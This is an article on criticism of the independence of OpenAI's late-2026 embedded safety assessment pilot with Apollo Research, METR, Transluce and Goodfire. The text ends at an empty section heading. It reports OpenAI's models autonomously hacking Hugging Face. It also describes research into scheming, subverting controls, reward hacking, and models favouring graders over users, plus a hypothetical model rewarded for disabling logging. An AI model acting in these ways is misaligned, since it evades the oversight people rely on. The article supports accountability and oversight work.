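# Criticism of the independence of OpenAI's November 2026 external safety assessment

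## What OpenAI announced and why its independence was questioned

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company to examine its AI models and its safety work. The organisations are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI calls these staff "embedded assessors" and the arrangement a pilot. For some weeks or months the assessors can see part of what OpenAI's own researchers see, and they may publish findings once OpenAI has removed confidential material.

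Within days, journalists and AI safety researchers objected that OpenAI keeps too much control over its external assessors. The company approves individual assessors, decides which employees they may interview and limits what they can examine. The assessors published many of these restrictions themselves, so few of the facts are in dispute. The disagreement is over how much assessors can learn and credibly tell the public under these restrictions.

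### From the Hugging Face attack to the November agreements

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a startup that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The models had acted autonomously, and details of the attack "shook the AI field", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The general public also came to worry about catastrophic risk from AI.

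By September OpenAI was under pressure to show that it took the problem seriously. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics of the company, attributed the timing more to public relations than to governance. Around the same time Anthropic, a rival AI company, pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge on 12 September, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

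Altman's phrase, "employee-like access", is loosely worded, but its plain meaning is roughly access to what a researcher at the company can see and use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' September commitments as covering training, evaluation and deployment, which is nearly everything that happens to a model inside the company that builds it. Critics have since judged the November agreements against that promise.

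OpenAI then set out what it wanted from assessors, before it had announced an agreement with anyone. On 22 September it published four areas for them to test and seven principles for them to follow, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). One of the principles gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. Apollo published its own principles eight days later, warning that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the access or resources they need, or if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

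The programme's credibility suffered in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise. Transluce dated its announcement 13 November, and OpenAI named all four organisations the following Monday in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI that same Monday, alleging that the company had "endangered the public", according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims. A company facing that accusation would clearly benefit from having respected outsiders examine its safety work. This is a good reason to ask how independent those outsiders are, though it is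 not evidence of bad faith.

### The four assessors

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. They will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that models do not attempt it even under strong tests, that models have not attempted it during use inside the company, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it if it occurred.

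METR is a nonprofit that evaluates what advanced models can do and how well their developers control them. Its early November report on how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development prompted concern across the field. At OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers don't want, in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and the model may learn to earn the reward in ways nobody wanted. This includes looking for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the monitoring systems.

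Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI uses these evaluations to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own research staff, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and "assessor" is an awkward word for it. A consultant who helps a company improve its product may do more for safety than an auditor would, but does not provide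 the public with an audit.

The four assignments overlap only a little. Apollo and METR both study how training affects a model's behaviour, Transluce studies the evaluations, and Goodfire studies the model's internals. None of the four is examining OpenAI's safety work as a whole, so nobody should expect any of their reports to answer the public's natural question of whether the company is safe.

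### How embedded work differs from testing a finished model

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that third parties have mostly tested frontier AI through external interfaces before a model's release. The tester sends the model prompts and infers from its answers what it can do and how it tends to behave, but cannot see how the company trained the model, what staff use it for, or whether anyone watches it while it works. GovAI argues for embedded assessments because much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern their models internally, and an AI system used inside a company can do damage before any outsider has had a chance to test it.

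Apollo's assignment makes the difference concrete. An outsider with ordinary access to a released model can at least begin to check whether strong tests bring out subversive behaviour, by writing such tests and running them. The rest of the assignment is out of reach from there:

- To find out whether training rewarded subversion, an assessor has to look at the training data and at checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different points in its training, and see how the behaviour changed from one to the next.
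- To find out whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, the assessor needs the company's records of that use.
- To find out whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, the assessor needs the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers or acts, in raw form. Transluce lists raw chains of thought among the privileges it had to negotiate for.

According to the passages of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what an evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the staff responsible. Embedding assessors also lets a company give access under stronger security controls, as GovAI notes, and a company can reasonably show visitors things on its own machines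 that it would never send out of the building.

Embedding assessors in a company tends to let them see more but also to make them less independent of it. Someone who tests a released model through an ordinary paid account needs no one's approval to start, choose a question or publish an answer. An embedded assessor works in OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI supplies Transluce's devices, computing power and desks. Transluce can ask for more access as the work goes on, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

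Testers who examine a model before its release also depend on the developer for access, so the older kind of testing is not fully independent either. In a November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI described the confidentiality and publication terms it attaches to such work. It also gave a good reason for using outside testers: they protect a company against "self-confirmation", the habit of finding what it hoped to find. They can do that only to the extent that the company does not steer them.

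### What OpenAI says the programme is for

OpenAI says the embedded assessors are to "give people a clearer view of how labs are evaluating and managing" potential risks. Altman told a Semafor conference on the day of the announcement that an outside opinion on the safety and robustness of AI systems would become increasingly valuable. The first assessments focus on models' alignment and the safeguards around them during training and internal use. OpenAI presents them as a complement to its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Mowshowitz, the company also presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and does not mention Altman's September pledge.

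Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on what it calls frontier assurances, gave the most direct defence. Ahmad wrote on X that the company was giving assessors deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use", and that it had picked the tools and models that matter most for assessing important and timely safety claims.

Ahmad's statement about the depth of access may well be accurate. Raw chains of thought, unreleased models and checkpoints from the largest reinforcement learning run are sensitive, and few outsiders have ever seen anything like them. But the critics' complaint is about how much the access covered and, above all, who set its limits. An assessor can have very deep access within limits set by the company, and will learn a great deal about what falls inside them.

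### The objections

Mother Jones, an American magazine, objected in November that OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams, chooses whom they may interview, and limits their access. In an April article on OpenAI, Mother Jones (2026) disclosed that its parent, the Center for Investigative Reporting, had sued the company for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies. The objections do not depend on the magazine's neutrality, however, because anyone can compare them with the terms that the assessors published.

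NPR's report, by Huo Jingnan, appeared on 18 November and compared the programme with Altman's promise. The main critic it quotes, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access", that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees in any real sense, and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. On this view, the word "employee" has lost its meaning, because no actual employee has to work without Slack and talk only to colleagues the company has cleared in advance.

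The other critic NPR quotes is Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. Korbak argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and said OpenAI overpromised in September and now wants to walk that back quietly. Korbak is in an open dispute with OpenAI and so is not a neutral witness, but knows the work first-hand, having been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

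Korbak's contrast between real access and a specific job is a little too sharp. In principles published before the agreements, Apollo recommends building embedded evaluations around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. An assessor testing a defined claim can reach a definite result, while a general look around may produce only impressions. The problem arises when the company also chooses the claims and decides what evidence counts, because it can then leave out the question it least wants answered.

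NPR writes that many researchers share these doubts but quotes only two by name. The best support for the doubts comes from the assessors. Transluce wrote that its access would go beyond what external evaluators have generally had, but that it was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. An organisation about to start work at OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate the limits on its access, so on this point its statement is stronger evidence than any outside critic's.

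OpenAI did not dispute the critics' description of the terms in its response to NPR. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen these relationships and share what it learned so that the industry could develop good practices. The company also said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not pre-approved, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. The lack of standards is a weaker defense than it sounds, because a company can give an assessor wide freedom before a standard requires it, and GovAI had published detailed recommendations eight weeks earlier.

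Mowshowitz, who wrote ten days after NPR, was glad that the programme existed, with credible partners and worthwhile questions, when in his view nobody was forcing OpenAI into it. But he was clear that it did not meet Altman's commitment, and he hoped the pilot would lead to something larger. That hope has some basis, because Transluce announced that the two sides intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, although they have not settled the details.

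In early December, criticism also came from within the programme. Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, one of the four assessors, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reported the complaint on 5 December in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, along with OpenAI's reply that it was a mischaracterisation. The complaint came less than three weeks after the announcement and made it harder to argue that the assessors were content with the terms they had accepted.

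### What independence means here

An assessor is independent to the extent that it can choose its people, questions and evidence, and publish its conclusions, without control by the company it assesses. Independence is separate from skill and honesty, which the critics have not attacked. Mowshowitz heads his discussion of the four organisations "Four Good Picks". But a skilled and honest assessor can still reach a false conclusion from evidence that somebody else selected, and readers of the report may be unable to tell.

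A company can exert control over an external assessment at several points, and the harm differs at each. One is the choice of assessors. OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary reasons to vet visitors. The concern is that a company could also use its veto to keep out a persistent critic, or that an organisation that wants the work might avoid proposing one.

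Apollo can speak freely only with OpenAI employees on an approved-staff list, which news reports call a whitelist. If someone who is not on the list gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This restriction affects what Apollo thinks to look for, because employees can point out questions an assessor has missed, while documents mostly help with questions the assessor already has. Von Arx gives this as the reason interviews matter: "They help you find your blind spots."

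Limits on what assessors may examine also limit what they can conclude. METR's agreement with OpenAI gives it real but limited independence. It sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments, but only within one selected training run and the access the two sides have agreed. If METR finds serious misbehaviour there, the finding stands regardless of what it could not examine. Finding none would be only weak evidence about any other run, and weaker still if OpenAI had reason to expect that this run would look good.

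The public may learn less than the assessors do. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential material before publishing a report, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which OpenAI uses itself but has not released. As a partial remedy, the assessors have negotiated the right to tell the public what limits they worked under and how those limits affected their conclusions, which Apollo calls meta-transparency. Transluce, for example, will list the access it requested and say which requests OpenAI declined.

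## OpenAI's approval of individual assessors, and the assessors' ties to the company

Transluce chooses the people it wants to send to OpenAI, and OpenAI reviews them before the pilot begins. Transluce does not say whether OpenAI can refuse someone on grounds other than security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, or whether OpenAI has to give reasons.

OpenAI probably has a similar right to approve individual assessors from Apollo, METR and Goodfire. Mother Jones described such approval as a general feature of the programme, and it would be strange for the company to vet assessors from only one of the four organisations. The grounds and procedure may still differ between agreements.

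OpenAI is not publicly known to have refused any individual assessor. This is only mildly reassuring, because a refusal would become public only if the assessor or the company disclosed it, and an organisation that expects OpenAI to reject someone can propose someone else.

### Telling a security check from a veto on critics

The case for some vetting is strong because the assessors will handle unreleased models, training data and records of how OpenAI's monitoring works. A person who leaked these could help a competitor or an attacker.

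Conflict of interest gives OpenAI the most discretion of the grounds Transluce lists, because nearly everybody in this small field has some conflict. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how people move between AI companies, the charities that fund safety work and the organisations that evaluate models. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was earlier a founding advisor at Transluce. Bak-Coleman, who is sceptical of the whole field, presents these ties as evidence that evaluators are too close to the industry. OpenAI could also use such ties to find a plausible conflict for almost any candidate it did not want.

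If one of the four organisations hired Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, and proposed Korbak for its team, OpenAI could refuse over a conflict of interest. Most people would agree that the conflict was real, but few outsiders would know better what to examine. Because a candidate can have a conflict and still be unusually useful, a real conflict doesn't by itself show that a refusal was fair.

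Written reasons for a refusal would help a little, because they would commit OpenAI to a ground that the assessor could dispute. But if the letter stayed private, the company could write "conflict of interest" without explaining further. A right to publish refusals would help more, because OpenAI would risk public criticism for an unfair one. The final report could tell readers most of what they need by stating how many people OpenAI turned down and on which grounds, without naming them. Transluce's promise to list declined requests covers models and documents, but Transluce will also document the conditions it worked under, which may let it mention a rejected colleague.

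Transluce can take disagreements about access, redactions "or other conditions" as far as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This presumably includes disputes over OpenAI's rejection of an individual assessor. An appeal would catch rejections made by honest mistake and some made dishonestly.

None of this helps if the assessor never proposes a critic in the first place. To prevent that, someone other than OpenAI and the assessor would have to choose the team, perhaps from a pool of people OpenAI had cleared before anyone knew their assignments. Bak-Coleman points out that embedded evaluation borrows from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The regulator employs those inspectors and assigns them to plants, so operators can't pick agreeable ones. OpenAI's pilot has no equivalent body to assign assessors.

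### Conflict disclosures and cool-off periods

OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period is the time that must pass before a person moves from one role to another, for instance from assessing a company to working for it. A company may want one to stop somebody who has just seen its secrets from joining a rival, while the public has more reason to want one that stops an assessor from writing a report with a job at the company in mind.

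The protection a conflict-of-interest rule gives the public depends on which ties it covers and how far back it reaches. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a published standard for outside evaluators, because its employment question covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation. Somebody who left the company a month earlier, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals are usually stricter. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

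Several of Bak-Coleman's examples involve organisations that are now working inside OpenAI:

- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which then credited Cunningham in a report that evaluated OpenAI. The conflict checklist in that report does not mention the earlier job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.
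- One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was literally correct.

Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's report for the job talks, so METR seems to have been open about them. The examples show that an evaluator can follow a disclosure rule and still leave out something many readers would want to know, but none of them shows that a finding was biased.

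The job talks seem more worrying than the past employment. A former employee knows how the company works and where its weak points are, and has nothing more to gain from it if they no longer hold shares. Someone hoping for a job offer, however, needs the company's goodwill while assessing it. A sensible rule would therefore require assessors to disclose past employment, which is a small burden, and bar them from negotiating for jobs with the company during the assessment or joining it for some time afterwards. Barring everyone who had worked at OpenAI in the past four years would exclude some of the assessors' best-informed staff.

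Transluce's own *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November, requires staff, board members and some contractors to report potential conflicts when they carry out or oversee an evaluation meant to provide public accountability. Transluce excludes anyone who works for the developer being evaluated or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent. Transluce itself holds no equity in AI developers. People who recently worked at OpenAI are not automatically excluded, but Transluce can exclude them or give the work extra scrutiny.

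### Payment, computing power and earlier work with OpenAI

Neither Transluce nor its staff are taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI does supply computing power, which is a much weaker inducement than a fee because it doesn't add to the staff's income. But the company is still funding the experiments this way, and could make some of them impractical by supplying too little.

Transluce also discloses indirect financial ties. In 2025, 6% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves, and by November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations, although its policy would allow them with disclosure. The percentages count only people who were employees when they gave, so the 6% would exclude a gift from a former OpenAI employee with a large shareholding.

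These numbers do not suggest a bias towards OpenAI in particular. Anthropic's employees gave about five times as much, and they may well own shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, so one could as easily worry that Transluce would be too hard on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman argues more broadly that wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund the charities behind many evaluators, so the evaluators depend indirectly on the industry's money. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. The comparison is a fair test of how the funding looks, which partly affects public trust. But depending on the industry in general is a different problem from being controlled by the company under assessment. A donor with no say over the work has far less influence on a finding than a company that decides what the assessor may see.

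METR has tested OpenAI's models for years. In survey answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named METR and Apollo among the independent labs that had tested early checkpoints and launch candidates of its o3 model. METR also measured GPT-5's time horizon, roughly the length of task that a model can complete on its own. At least through 2025, METR's stated practice was to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits.

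More recently, METR evaluated OpenAI and other companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and wrote the public version after each company had approved what non-public information METR could disclose. OpenAI and METR also recently stress-tested one of OpenAI's monitoring systems together, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. The pilot therefore extends a relationship that already gave OpenAI some say over what METR published.

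Apollo's history with OpenAI is closer to collaboration. The two have worked together on three research projects that Apollo Research lists in its announcement:

- They stress-tested training methods that OpenAI had designed to prevent scheming.
- They examined how a model's behaviour changes when it is aware of being evaluated or overseen.
- They found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leadership says it wants.

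Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. OpenAI supplies Apollo with computing power and tools for the current pilot.

Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI creates what accountants call a self-review threat, the risk that an auditor finds it harder to criticise work it helped to produce. Apollo must now judge whether OpenAI's training rewards subversion, after working with the company on training meant to prevent something very similar. However, Apollo published the result of the third project even though it was unflattering. The joint work also taught Apollo's staff how OpenAI trains its models, which they would otherwise have to spend part of the four-month assessment learning. On balance, the earlier work looks more like an advantage than a reason for distrust, provided readers know about it.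 Apollo also offers a monitoring product, Watcher, which may give it a commercial interest in good relations with AI companies generally.

Future access is probably the benefit OpenAI can most easily withhold from these three organisations. Transluce and METR both expect to do follow-up assessments. An assessor that has built its research programme around seeing inside frontier AI companies will know it could lose that access, even if OpenAI never threatens it, and disclosing payments will not reveal this pressure. Bak-Coleman makes a similar point about AEF-1, arguing that it cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

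### Goodfire as a possible acquisition and a contractor

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches, Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire. OpenAI explored buying the startup for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* says the talks were about an acquisition or a partnership, and reports that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

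Mowshowitz relays that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could do more good, or be more valuable, outside the company, and leaves readers to judge its motives. Refusing that much money is some evidence that Goodfire's leaders want to keep their distance from OpenAI, but Goodfire still has a commercial interest in the relationship. OpenAI may make another offer, and it is the sort of customer an interpretability startup would want to keep.

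Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over the startup. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire has a rival of OpenAI as a shareholder and OpenAI as a possible buyer. These two interests might influence Goodfire in opposite directions, but they cannot be assumed to cancel out.

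The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, holds that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the AI companies they assess. Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff are among those who signed in a personal capacity. The condition is hard to apply to Goodfire because its researchers will do the work on Goodfire's own platform. If OpenAI pays for that, the assessment is itself the commercial business. Mowshowitz makes essentially this point in comparing the role to contract work.

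Goodfire's work may not suffer, since a contractor who flattered OpenAI's researchers would be useless to them. The problem arises if OpenAI cites Goodfire's presence, or its published findings, as independent assurance.

### Evidence from pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether a client's control changes what auditors report comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Ordinarily the plant picks and pays its auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year field experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

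They worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to a new system. The other plants went on choosing and paying their auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and measured the pollution again.
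- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate the readings had been.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The repeat measurements indicated that the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which would be unlikely if the auditors had only been careless. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and those that had polluted most made the largest cuts.

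Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in honesty between firms do not explain the result. Mowshowitz and others have good grounds to trust the people at Apollo, METR and Transluce, but the Gujarat results suggest that it is unwise to rely on assessors' character when their incentives discourage truthful reporting.

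The researchers changed the selection of auditors, the source of payment and the checking together, and later the auditors' pay as well. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant. The repeat measurements may have caused most of it, since an auditor who expects someone to check a reading has a strong reason to get it right whoever pays. Citing the 80% as the effect of ending client control alone would be a mistake.

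The Gujarat auditors also differed from OpenAI's assessors in ways that make a direct comparison unreliable. They sold a routine service, and a plant that disliked an honest report could hire another auditor the next year. Transluce takes no fee, and the nonprofits in the programme depend heavily on their reputation for candour with donors and other researchers. They publish under their own names for an expert audience, whereas the pollution audits went to a regulator. Outright falsification like that in Gujarat is likely to be much rarer among them, and nobody has accused them of it.

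The comparison is less reassuring in another respect, because a false pollution reading is easier to detect. A second team with the right instrument can find the error within days. Whether a training run rewarded subversion is a matter of judgement, which depends on the tests the assessor chose and how the assessor read ambiguous results. An assessor who wanted to be invited back would not have to falsify anything, only choose the gentler of two reasonable interpretations, which a person can do without noticing.

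OpenAI's programme has adopted only part of one of the Gujarat reforms, in that Transluce receives no payment from the company it assesses. OpenAI picked the organisations and must approve the staff of at least one, Transluce. The four assignments barely overlap, so no assessor can check another's result. Repeat checking would be the easiest missing part to add, because OpenAI could keep its security screening and its choice of organisations and would only have to let a second assessor re-examine a random sample of the first one's evidence.

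## Which employees the assessors may question

Assessors approved by OpenAI still need its staff to explain what the evidence means. Training records can show that a model was rewarded for some behaviour, but they are less likely to show why the team set up the reward that way or whether anyone objected at the time. OpenAI decides which employees may talk freely to assessors, and it can often decide whether the assessors may publish what they heard.

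### The approved-staff list

Apollo's rules are the best known. Its assessors can talk freely with employees on the approved-staff list and can ask OpenAI for permission to talk to others. According to NPR, if an employee who is not on the list contacts Apollo first, Apollo has to involve OpenAI once the conversation becomes substantive. NPR's account does not make clear how much the employee can say before then.

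The list will hardly hinder the assessors if it has fifty names and OpenAI answers requests within a day. But with five names and two weeks for each request, Apollo could spend a good part of its four months waiting, and would probably stop asking for people who were only possibly useful.

OpenAI has fair reasons to want a list. Its employees know many secrets unrelated to the assessment, and some would speak confidently about work they left months ago. The company is defending a lawsuit by California's attorney general over its safety practices, so its lawyers presumably want to know who is discussing those practices with outsiders. A list can also help employees, because those on it know they have permission to talk.

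The rule about employees who make the first contact is harder to defend. Employees who approach an outside assessor are more likely than most to think that something is wrong and to want to keep the approach from management. Under the rule, OpenAI learns of the approach and presumably who made it, since it could hardly approve a conversation without knowing who would take part. Even if the company approved every such conversation, the rule would still discourage people from starting one. A milder version would have the assessor notify someone outside management, such as the Safety and Security Committee, without naming the employee.

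### Which assessors may interview staff

Von Arx counted only two assessors that seem free to talk to employees, but NPR did not report which two. OpenAI lets assessors talk to its staff according to what each evaluation needs, so identifying the two requires checking the separate terms for each organisation.

Apollo is clearly one of the two. For the first stage of Apollo's work, OpenAI promised access to "researchers who can provide context", according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. The phrase describes people who can explain the training records, but it may not cover a manager whom Apollo wants to ask about a decision.

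It is less clear whether METR may interview employees. OpenAI says METR's access will include samples from checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks during training and evaluation, and monitoring records for the selected run. OpenAI does not mention interviews, but the list may be incomplete, and METR's staff will surely have to talk to someone at OpenAI to run their experiments. The terms Transluce published for its own work cover models, evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents. They do not mention interviews either, though Transluce could still request some.

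Goodfire may be the other assessor Von Arx had in mind, since it would almost certainly have to talk to OpenAI's researchers to help them debug training. But it would be talking to them as a contractor talks to a client. If Goodfire is the other assessor, Apollo is the only one of the three more audit-like assessors with a recognised right to question staff.

Transluce probably loses the most from the lack of interviews. It has to judge whether OpenAI's evaluations catch deception and reward hacking, and the employees who built those evaluations know which tests they abandoned and which results they distrust. People writing a safety case have little reason to include the doubts they had while writing it.

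### How a conversation becomes a published finding

Apollo may not simply publish what an employee tells it. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo, the procedure works like this:

1. An assessor learns something relevant in a discussion with an employee. The restriction covers publication, so the assessor can presumably use the information at once to decide what to examine next.
2. To publish it, Apollo needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI, meaning an official statement that confirms the information, or evidence of its own that establishes the same finding.
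3. If OpenAI declines to attest and Apollo cannot establish the finding by itself, Apollo has to leave the information out. It may tell readers that OpenAI declined, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

OpenAI lists "Employee discussions and attestation" among the protocols for the whole programme, so any other assessor who talks to staff probably works under similar rules.

In a hypothetical example, an engineer on the approved-staff list tells Apollo about a mistake in a reinforcement learning run. For part of the run, the automatic grader gave full marks when the model switched off a logging tool to finish its tasks faster. The team fixed the grader but continued training from the same checkpoint, so the model may have kept this behavior. This would bear directly on Apollo's first claim, that training did not reward subversion.

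Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to the mistake, and OpenAI does. Apollo can then report the mistake publicly with the company's official confirmation, which gives readers stronger evidence than a remark by an unnamed engineer.

Alternatively, Apollo may not need the attestation. It could search the training data from the period the engineer mentioned, find the rewarded episodes, and test checkpoints from before and after to see whether the model became more likely to disable logging. Apollo could publish the result as its own finding, although OpenAI might still ask for redactions. This would be the best outcome for the public, because readers would not have to rely on the engineer's memory or the company's word.

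OpenAI might also offer to confirm a milder statement, such as "staff identified and corrected a grading error". That would be true but would omit that training continued from the affected checkpoint. Apollo would have to either publish the weaker statement or treat the offer as a refusal.

In the worst case, OpenAI declines and Apollo lacks the data for that part of the run. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something relevant to the first claim, and that its own conclusion is less certain as a result. It presumably can't describe the mistake, since that would amount to publishing it. Readers would know that something was missing, but not whether OpenAI refused because the engineer was wrong or because the details were commercially sensitive or embarrassing.

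The engineer might instead say that two colleagues warned a manager about the grader before the run started, and that the manager went ahead anyway. Testing checkpoints cannot establish this. Apollo can publish it only if a document it can see records the warning, or if OpenAI attests to it. The procedure therefore works fairly well for facts about models, but badly for facts about how people at OpenAI made decisions. Those decisions matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know how the company manages risk.

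Some kind of confirmation is reasonable, because employees misremember things or confuse one run with another, and an outsider who has been in the building for three weeks may not notice. Journalists also check what their sources tell them, but a journalist with two good sources can publish over a company's objection. Apollo would probably still need an attestation if a second engineer gave the same account, because both accounts would come from employee discussions.

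Asking for an attestation can also expose the person who talked. If only three people knew about the warning to the manager, OpenAI could easily guess where Apollo heard about it. An assessor who wants to protect that person might decide not to ask, and would then have no refusal by OpenAI to report.

Apollo's right to disclose refusals gives OpenAI some reason to refuse rarely, because a report that listed six declined attestations would look bad for a company that set up the programme to reassure people. That reason is stronger if Apollo can say more about the subject of each refusal. Learning that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about how it graded its largest run would worry readers far more than learning only the number of refusals.

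### What open interviews and Slack would add

In the invented example, the engineer's most useful contribution was to tell Apollo where to look, which is Von Arx's point about blind spots. A large training run produces far more records than six people can read in four months, so they could easily overlook a grading mistake that affected a small part of the run. Apollo would still benefit under the attestation rule, since it can follow up a tip that it may never publish, but it would lose the benefit if the engineer is not on the list and decides that contacting Apollo is too risky.

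OpenAI replied that assessors can ask for employees it has not pre-approved. This answers the complaint that the list is closed, but it answers the complaint about blind spots less well, because an assessor has to know whom to ask for. Apollo can request the engineer who ran the grader once it suspects a problem with the grader, but until then it has no particular reason to choose that engineer over the company's many others.

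The reply, as NPR reported it, did not deal with Von Arx's other objection, that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack.

Slack messages would give assessors a record written at the time by people who were probably just trying to get the work done. In an interview, an employee describes past events to an outsider, knowing that the answer might end up in a report. If the two colleagues in the example had warned their manager on Slack, the message would show what they said and when, and might let Apollo establish the warning without an attestation. The lack of Slack access and the attestation rule therefore make each other worse, because assessors with fewer written records to check need OpenAI's confirmation for more of what they hear.

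Full access would still be a lot to ask for. A company's Slack contains personal matters, legal advice, customer information and product plans, and many employees would write less frankly if they knew outsiders could read their messages. Ordinary employees don't usually see every private channel either. OpenAI could instead open only the channels of the team that ran the training under assessment, or let an assessor submit search terms and have someone outside that team remove personal and legal material from the results. Either would give Apollo much of the benefit while exposing much less private information.

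### The dismissals of October 2026

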